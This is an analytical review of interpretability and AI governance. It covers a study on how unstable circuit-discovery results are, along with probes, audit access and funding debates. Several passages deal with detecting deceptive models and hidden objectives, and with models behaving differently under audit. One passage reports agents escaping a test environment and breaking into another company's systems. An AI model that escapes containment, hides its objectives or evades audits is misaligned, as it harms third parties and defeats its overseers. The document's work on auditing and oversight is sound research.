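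An analyst looking for the circuit has to decide how to score the model's 32,491 connections, how to disable a connection, which altered prompts to take replacement activations from, how to measure a circuit's success, and how much success is enough. The wording of the prompts and the random choice of examples can also vary. Mahale took every setting from published work, registered the plan before the main run, and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome, to avoid presenting either as a surprise.

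The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of those, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the required standard, and the other 8,279 did not. A fixed program then turned each qualifying circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under Annex IV. The statement specified whether the behaviour depended mainly on the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed, so there were nine possible statements.

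All nine statements occurred, and two analyses picked at random produced different ones 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it came from a sparse circuit in the late layers. Two companies could therefore use the same software on the same model and file opposite accounts of where it does the same task. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either one.

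### Ten analysts in three camps

Mahale calls the 73.2% a *flip rate*. The formula is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where *N* is the number of analyses, *n* is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum covers all the statements. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and four of them give one statement, three give another and three give a third. Each analyst can be compared with nine others, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 comparisons. The analysts agree in 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24 of them. The flip rate is 1 − 24/90, or about 73%, almost exactly what Mahale found.

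Mahale also proposes a rule, called *filability*, for when a statement is fit to file. The most common statement must account for at least 1 − α of all the analyses, where α is the regulator's tolerance for disagreement. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, so even the loosest requires at least 80% of the analyses to produce the same statement. In the example, eight of the ten analysts would have to agree, but only four do. The result for GPT-2 small, 41.1%, is about half the required share.

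That rule is not very strict. If eight analysts gave one statement and the other two agreed on a different one, 36% of the pairs of analysts would still disagree. The rule also doesn't test whether a statement is true, since all ten analysts could make the same mistake.

Analyses can also agree on a statement because it is uninformative. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the most common statement, and these circuits account for 2,692 of the 3,107 analyses that reached it. But when Mahale picked that many connections at random, they also always led to a single statement, because they touched every component of the model. Most of the agreement in the study therefore came from circuits too large to reveal much about where the behaviour happens.

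### When analysts share more of their choices

Mahale recalculated the flip rate for analysts who had some of their choices in common.

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Only the model, the task and the software | 73.2% |
| The same random choice of examples | 73.1% |
| The same way of disabling connections | 70.1% |
| The same measure of a circuit's success | 59.4% |
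| The same circuit size | 27.5% |
| The same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Agreeing on any single setting doesn't solve the problem. Of the settings analysts choose, the measure of success matters most, but analysts who use the same measure still disagree about the result more than half the time. Circuit size matters much more, but analysts don't choose it directly because it depends on their settings. Even when the statement names only the early, middle or late layers (last row), the flip rate is above the 20% limit that Mahale set in advance.

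The figures for circuits of equal size are averages of very different results. With the full statement, the largest circuits never disagreed, but between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed at every size up to 2,000 connections. An analyst who wants a circuit small enough to understand would be working at the sizes where disagreement was more common.

Still, the discovered circuits contain real information. When circuit size was fixed and left out of the statement, they disagreed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for randomly chosen connections. Without that control, the random circuits looked more stable than the discovered ones, but Mahale warns against taking that comparison at face value.

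The flip rate depends on the mix of settings. One of the four measures of success almost always accepted a circuit, so it supplied 52% of the final results instead of a quarter. A regulator who considered a different set of choices reasonable would get a different rate. The study also covers only one task and one model, which is tiny by current standards. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m, which is also small, but hasn't run it. Mahale also develops Glassbox, a circuit-analysis toolkit meant to automate Annex IV documentation for any language model, and companies may start using it before the repeat is done.

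### Whether there is one explanation to find

Auditors might disagree because their tool is noisy or because the model has several correct explanations. More data and better methods would reduce the noise, but even unlimited data would not narrow several correct explanations down to one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) draw this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* and measure the instability without claiming to know its cause. They repeatedly resampled the same examples and searched for the circuit again. Across three models and three tasks, two circuits found this way shared an average of 56% of their connections. Results varied more for Llama models with a billion parameters than for GPT-2 small, which suggests that the problem may not disappear in larger models.

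Méloux and others had earlier examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for multiple explanations in ordinary language models. Yavuz started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba", the intermediate step in the reasoning, after researchers removed 18 neurons.

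Yavuz tested whether such a group is the only one that can change the answer. In three smaller models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each of a set of similar riddles and replaced their activations with ones from a simpler question, trying all 4,096 combinations of the 12. For the *Lion King* riddle, replacing four neurons was enough to change the answer in one model. Across the models, replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, there were two groups with no neuron in common that could each change the answer alone. Two auditors could then name entirely different neurons as the cause, each with a successful experiment as evidence. Such separate groups appeared mostly when the model's confidence in its answer was low, although Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some of the data.

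This is consistent with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that networks contain explanations researchers can extract and that faithfulness to the model is well defined, because several explanations can be faithful to the same model. Having several may not bother a scientist, but it lets a company choose which one to file.

The differences between circuits may also matter less than they seem to. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with rare words looked different from circuits found with common words, but both sets worked about equally well on both kinds of words. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If the same is true of Mahale's circuits, the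 flip rate measures differences between descriptions of one mechanism.

Circuits that perform the same computation should succeed and fail on the same inputs, so Mahale checked which example sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits had the same result, right or wrong, on 60% of the examples, but chance would produce nearly all of that agreement. They scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

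However, some of the circuits may barely have done the task. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% and rose with circuit size, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Guessing between the two names would give 50% accuracy, and two guessers would agree only by chance. The low score is therefore partly evidence of bad circuits, not of good circuits that work in different ways. But the larger, more accurate circuits also scored below 0.05, which supports Mahale. Either way, it is worrying for a regulator that published settings allowed such poor circuits.

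### Prescribing the settings

A regulator could prescribe every setting, including the examples. Analysts would then get practically the same circuit, but they would also share any error in the prescription. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that a common measure of faithfulness gave the worse of two circuits the better score in 13% to 24% of comparisons, depending on the method that had produced the circuits. If a regulator required that measure, analysts would sometimes agree on the wrong circuit.

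Researchers are also trying to make the methods more stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues advise repeating the search and keeping only the connections that turn up in most runs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, repeats the search on three samples of the data and reports how much the circuits overlap. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% over at least 100 samples. These checks mostly address the choice of examples. In Mahale's study, giving analysts the same examples made almost no difference while their other settings still varied. A circuit could therefore pass such a check and still look quite different to an analyst who used another method.

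Some of the variation may also come from the model itself. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a scoring method that usually yields more consistent circuits when the examples change. But when they changed the sentence pattern and kept the task the same, the model appeared to use different circuits, in one case with almost no overlap between two groups of patterns. If they are right, analysts using a standard set of prompts would agree about those prompts, but a regulator would learn little from their findings about how the model handles others. Since people can phrase a request in countless ways, Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

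Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed replications and criticisms of published work. Practices that proved useful would gradually become guidelines rather than fixed rules. For example, researchers who swap activations between prompts would try several sets of prompts and report how the result changes. Their precedents include the minimum reporting standards that biologists adopted for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Barez and colleagues also propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims. Guidelines like these would let a second analyst see what the first one did. They wouldn't make the two agree, but they might have exposed the conflict between the 2023 and 2024 papers sooner.

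### Probes and narrower claims

Probes avoid much of this trouble. Two auditors who use the same procedure to fit a simple linear probe to the same labelled activations will get practically the same formula. Auditors can still disagree about which examples to use, which layer to read and how high a score should count as an alarm. If a probe gives an 82% chance of a lie, an auditor with an 80% cut-off will report one, but an auditor with a 90% cut-off won't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* stresses that probes need carefully chosen data. But a probe involves fewer choices than a circuit, and a regulator could specify most of them.

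Mahale tested only circuits, so the 73.2% doesn't apply to probes. A similar study of probes would be worth doing. Probes can't replace circuits in every filing, though, because they don't show how a model reaches its decisions.

Companies could also make the statement vaguer, but this helps only a little. Mahale's simplest version, meant for a person affected by a decision, had only two possible forms, yet it still differed in 39.5% of pairs. The more common form appeared 72.9% of the time, below the 80% that the loosest rule requires.

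A more promising kind of narrow claim describes one experiment exactly. In another test, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero while a small model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Any auditor with the model could repeat that. But when Yavuz gave the same neurons the values they had on other capital-city questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons apparently supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign that it concerned any particular city. A company that filed only the first result could badly mislead a regulator about what those neurons do, even though the result is true and repeatable.

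Mahale's protocol is meant to prevent this. A company would list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each. It would publish the program that turns results into statements, then report what share of the analyses support the statement it filed. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which setting is correct. But a company that writes its own list can leave out settings that give unfavorable results, so the reported share would mean more if a standards body or an independent auditor drew up the list.

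### Whether behavioural tests would pass

Behavioural tests also depend on settings. Many of them use an AI model, which needs instructions, to judge whether another model's answers are harmful. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of the variation came from small differences in wording.

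Zhang's figures allow a rough test of Mahale's rule. Suppose a regulator rejected any model that gave harmful answers to more than 20% of the requests (an illustrative limit).

| Model | Instructions under which it passes | Share of the commoner verdict | Meets the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 12 | 100% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 of 12 | 100% | Yes |
| MiniMax M2 | 12 of 12 | 100% | Yes |
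| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 12 | 83% | Yes |
| GLM-5 | 8 of 12 | 67% | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 of 12 | 75% | No |

The wording can change the verdict on a model near the limit, but not on one well below it. With a limit of 40%, all six models would pass every time. Zhang's main experiment is a much easier test than Mahale's because it varied only the judge's instructions. Changing the judge adds more disagreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that one judge labelled most answers in one category unsafe on the grounds that language models are unfit to advise on regulated subjects, a criterion the other judges didn't apply.

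Government testers have had similar problems. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave the same model the same set of school maths problems. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy, while the Americans measured 96.4%. The institutes compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

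Some settings matter less. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests that a larger group of government institutes ran on two AI agents. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect on how often the agents succeeded. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, and one agent did worse when the testers made its output more random.

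Behavioural testers can also resolve their disagreements more easily. The maths problems had known answers, so the three institutes could work out what had gone wrong. Zhang's instructions produced different verdicts on some DeepSeek answers, but people could read those answers and decide which verdicts were right. Analysts who disagree about whether GPT-2 small completes a sentence in its early or late layers have no agreed answer to check against, and comparing their code won't produce one if the model has more than one correct explanation.

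## What governments should fund and require

A regulator who receives two conflicting analyses of a model could pay for research into better methods, but the same money could buy more realistic behavioural tests, better computer security or more inspectors. The argument from opportunity cost is that interpretability can work and still be the wrong thing to fund if something else would reduce more risk for the same money.

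### Whether other work would do more good

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie concluded that most of the aims of interpretability research are probably better pursued by other means. He thought the main aim, detecting deception, was out of reach. In a later review, he points out that the first major demonstrations of deceptive AI came from studying behaviour, and that Apollo Research produced one using only prompts. He also thinks Google DeepMind and OpenAI reduced risk more by testing their systems and publishing safety policies than by studying their models' internals. Even a complete solution to interpretability would leave the dangers that don't involve deception, so he puts more weight on getting companies and governments to coordinate.

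The essay also warned that interpretability might do harm, because people who understand models better can build more powerful ones. Charbel-Raphaël has mostly withdrawn this claim. The research has not significantly increased models' abilities so far, though he wouldn't be very surprised if it one day led to a way of training them on much less data. He still thinks the field's priorities are wrong. At the time of the review, he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. The subtraction that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 testable again is probably the best candidate for a counterexample, but it was too simple to vindicate the ambitious research he was criticising.

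Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that the uses of new science are hard to foresee, citing electricity and Galileo's astronomy. Critics of the pragmatic turn make the same argument. Ngo considers interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and thinks this is enough to recommend it. Charbel-Raphaël had written that AI should be safe by design, so that nobody needs to inspect it afterwards. Ngo answered that people can design safe networks only if they understand what goes on inside them.

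Ngo's reply is a good reason to fund some interpretability research, but it doesn't help a government decide how much, because supporters of any young science could make the same argument. His examples of astronomy and electricity also fit badly with Amodei's case for urgency, since their benefits took generations to arrive and Amodei expected very powerful AI within a few years. Ngo also agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

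### What the next million would buy

The value of additional funding depends partly on how much others already spend. One interpretability company, Goodfire, has raised at least $200 million. Its first large round, less than a year after its founding, brought in $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). For comparison, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit working on several kinds of AI safety, obtained a total of over $30 million in commitments in 2025.

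The comparison is rough because Goodfire's investors bought shares and expect a profit, and some of their money will go to product development. The figures also leave out research inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which may cost more than either amount. Still, they weaken the argument that governments must fund interpretability because companies won't. Investors will pay for tools that customers want to buy, but they have less reason to pay for repeating published experiments or for tools that help an auditor find fault with the investors' own models. Public money would probably add more in those two areas.

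Barez and colleagues recommend dividing investment among interpretability, behavioural testing, training methods, monitoring and technical work on governance. They want funders to estimate how much safety mechanistic research would add, compared with other uses of the money, before investing heavily in it. This research can be expensive. One tool for tracing circuits can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips for a model with only 9 billion parameters. The benefits are harder to estimate, but a fair trial comparing auditors with and without tools for examining a model's internals would help measure some of them.

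Hendrycks and Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers. They would reduce resources for mechanistic interpretability and, for planning purposes, "assume it will not work out". But they don't want all such research to stop.

A government could follow the advice on planning without cutting the research budget. A coastal town can pay for research into predicting storms and still build its sea wall as if no warning will come. Similarly, a government could fund interpretability research while writing AI safety rules that work even if nobody ever builds a reliable scan for deception. The case for cutting the budget is weaker, because it relies on what past spending achieved. A decade of disappointing results makes success less likely, but the remaining work could still be worth funding if it is cheap or if success would be very valuable.

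### Developers that promote, use and report on the tools

Hendrycks and Hiscott also suspect that mechanistic interpretability owes some of its popularity to its backers. They think the attention it gets should depend more on its track record than on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Anthropic's chief executive campaigns for the research, and the company has invested in Goodfire, which sells an interpretability platform. Anthropic also uses internal tools to assess its own models and writes the public reports on the results. A company in this position could easily overrate its tools or publish mostly reassuring findings, even without meaning to mislead anyone.

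Charbel-Raphaël worries about "safety washing", in which safety research makes a company look responsible while it builds dangerous systems. He quotes Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, on a policy memo that apparently dismissed AI safety advocates by claiming that mechanistic interpretability had been solved.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a finding, not proof that it is false. Developers have published some of the strongest evidence against their own tools. Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes, and Anthropic wrote that internal tools mainly help auditors with easier targets. Critics can have conflicts of interest too. Hendrycks, for example, helped develop the rival method that the commentary recommends.

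Developers also have reasons to keep auditors from using interpretability on their models, even if they sincerely praise it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an audit can expose flaws that damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits. While lobbying on a draft of the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

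Defenders can reply that outside access would deal with most of this problem. If independent auditors could run the same tools on the same model, nobody would have to take the developer's word for the results. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that access still depends on developers' discretion and is often limited to querying the model.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An investigation on those terms can't do much to answer the charge of self-interest.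 An independent investigation would need someone other than the developer to choose the questions and decide what is published.

### What more access would let auditors do

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which includes the model's weights, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents, code and the company's own test results. Much of their case doesn't depend on interpretability. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the model's output, and use this to construct attacks far more efficiently than by trial and error. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models whose weights they had. Both these attacks and retraining a copy of a model to look for dangerous abilities would still work if every theory about features and circuits were wrong.

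Their argument from interpretability is less convincing. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a capable language model's activations will almost certainly encode what the user has just said, so the classifier would succeed whether or not the model panders.

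The main objection to white-box access is the risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with enough activations and gradients (measures of how the output responds to small changes) might reconstruct parts of a model, or even its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, under confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. Employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly recruit them.

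*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Black-box access is less risky than deeper access and works on any kind of system. The results also describe how the system actually behaves, unless the model detects the audit and behaves differently. The proposal allows stronger access where an audit needs it, so governments would need to decide which audits do.

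Goyal and colleagues tested this on three kinds of audit. For each, they trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of the model they could see and how many queries they could make. In the first audit, the auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large. This makes sense because this kind of unfairness is defined by the model's outputs.

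In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance at catching this, no matter how many queries they made. The auditor did better with access to the model's raw score and last hidden layer, and better still with access to the layer nearest the input. The developer had chosen false answers that looked plausible, but their activations didn't match the query.

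The third audit looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 examples but no activations averaged an AUROC of 0.90. With activations from one layer near the output, it reached 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing on average. The comparison may overstate the benefit of internal access, because the auditor received the text only as compressed word counts, and a language model that read the replies might have caught more lies.

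These results suggest that a regulator could require different access for different audits, and that a lie detector may need only a small part of the model. But the auditors did far worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for two models it was close to chance on one of the new kinds. More training examples often made this worse, perhaps because the auditors learned details specific to the lies they trained on. Requiring access to activations would not give auditors examples of kinds of deception that nobody has seen.

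### A proposal to pilot internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that many rules already assume more than auditors can check. Both work for Lexsi Labs, an AI company, so they may have a commercial interest in what regulators ask for. They reviewed 21 laws, codes and other governance instruments. For each, they compared the level of access its evidence presupposes with the highest level outside evaluators routinely get. There is an "audit gap" wherever evaluators get less access than the evidence presupposes.

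They found such a gap in every instrument. Singapore's AI Verify had the smallest because it mostly covers things that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness. They rated California's SB 53 worst. This 2025 law requires developers of the most advanced models to report on catastrophic risks.

That rating depends heavily on interpretation. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that SB 53 accepts a company's own reports as evidence. They see a severe gap because they read the law as relying on companies being able to rule out hidden objectives. But a law can require a company to describe how it assesses a risk even if the company can't rule the risk out. They acknowledge that some of the gap may be deliberate, since regulators often require a careful process where they can't verify the result. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal texts. Their review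 makes a good case that behavioural tests can't support claims that a risk is absent, but a weaker one that governments everywhere have demanded such claims.

Their first two recommendations need no new science. Laws should specify what behavioural tests can establish, and should set different standards for measurable abilities and for claims that a model has no hidden objective. They also want evaluators who already test models voluntarily before release to try out internal evidence. In their pilot, a developer might claim that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and would support this with three results:

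- a probe that recognises the relevant requests, with an AUROC of at least 0.95;
- an experiment in which disabling certain components makes the model refuse much less often;
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent evaluator would repeat the analyses on secure hardware, within a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome even if the analyses failed. An independent party would set the minimum scores, so that the developer and its evaluator couldn't agree on easier ones.

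The example claim is a poor match for the problem, because behavioural tests can largely measure whether a model refuses certain requests, while the audit gap is widest for hidden objectives. The evaluator would also follow the developer's published code, which would catch invented results but not a favourable choice of settings. In Mahale's study of circuits, the choice of settings was enough to change the explanation. Only probes and smaller experiments, on models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters, are practical on secure hardware today, so the full pilot could not yet run on the largest models.

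Seth and Sankarapu disagree that better behavioural tests would be enough for AI, as they are for aircraft. They reply that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI models do, and that physics limits the conditions a plane will meet. They accept that interpretability is immature, so they want the pilot scheme to be voluntary. Some people would rather design safeguards that limit the damage even if a model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu welcome these safeguards but point out that they don't reveal whether the model has a hidden objective.

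The objection they take most seriously is that a regulator might replace weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence that only looks more scientific. They would require three kinds of result so that nothing depends on a single method. This helps only if the methods fail in different ways, and all three could go wrong together if they relied on the same unrepresentative examples. If the pilot fails, they would have governments demand narrower safety claims from developers, which is a sensible fallback. They would also reconsider if pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling safe models from deceptive ones. AuditBench, where prompting tools did best, is already some evidence of this.

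### Rules that don't require looking inside

Governments can also regulate AI in ways that don't involve examining a model's activations and would still work if interpretability research failed completely. They can require companies to report serious incidents, pay for the harm they cause, or release a model to a few users before offering it to everyone.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, but Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting. A legislature could widen the definition to cover escapes from test environments and unauthorised access to other people's computers. This would give regulators information they currently lack, and it would not require any advance in interpretability.

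Liability gives companies a financial reason to find problems by whatever method works best, so a government doesn't have to choose between interpretability and the alternatives. But a victim has to prove what caused the harm, and the company usually has most of the evidence. Courts may therefore need some of the same access as auditors. Liability also works poorly for a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it.

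Staged release lets developers observe real use before many people are at risk. Barez and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which developers release systems with behavioural safeguards and add interpretability tools when those are ready. They argue that waiting for complete understanding would delay useful products and the experience gained from running them. A gradual release will reveal common faults and honest mistakes, but it may not reveal a model that behaves well only until it has more users or more power. It also comes too late to prevent harm from a company's own use of the model before release.

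These rules all depend on someone noticing bad behaviour, so they would miss a hidden objective that hasn't yet affected behaviour. This is a reason to add internal inspection, but not to delay the other rules until inspection works.

### What each side accepts

The disagreement over funding is mostly about how much to spend. Hendrycks and Hiscott would keep some exploratory work, Ngo concedes that the field attracts too many beginners, and Barez and colleagues warn against investing too much in interpretability. A government could largely satisfy both sides by paying for interpretability research that has to compete with the best behavioural method, along with some basic science that makes testable predictions.

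Disclosure is the easiest policy for both sides to accept. Amodei wants companies to publish how they use interpretability in safety testing, and critics who expect the tools to fail have little reason to object if companies must also publish the failures. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state the auditors' access and methods, because readers need both to interpret the results properly. Barez and colleagues add that a report should state how much of the model the analysis covered. The claim that no deception circuit was found in the components examined is much weaker than the claim that the model has none.

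Support for auditor access also extends beyond the defenders of mechanistic interpretability. Auditors need a model's activations to use the method that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, and they need its weights, or an interface that can work with the weights, to attack or retrain it. The main opposition comes from developers, who fear for their trade secrets and security. A regulator could start by requiring an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, and demand more access only for audits that need it.

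Using internal findings as evidence is more contentious. Critics can accept a warning from a probe as a reason to investigate, and many defenders agree that a scan that finds no problems isn't enough to justify a release. Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic analysis should not count as sufficient evidence, and Seth and Sankarapu want to test whether evaluators can reproduce such analyses before regulators rely on them. The two sides still disagree about how much a clean scan should add to the evidence from good behavioural tests.

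Few people on either side want to make interpretability a condition of release now. Amodei thought lawmakers wouldn't know what to require, and Barez and colleagues would generally let developers release systems that meet well-defined practical standards, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. The two sides disagree more about the future. Seth and Sankarapu imagine that by 2028 a developer could send European regulators a certificate from a 72-hour audit, with scores for the audit's probes and experiments. Hendrycks and Hiscott would advise those regulators to plan on the assumption that such a certificate will never be useful.
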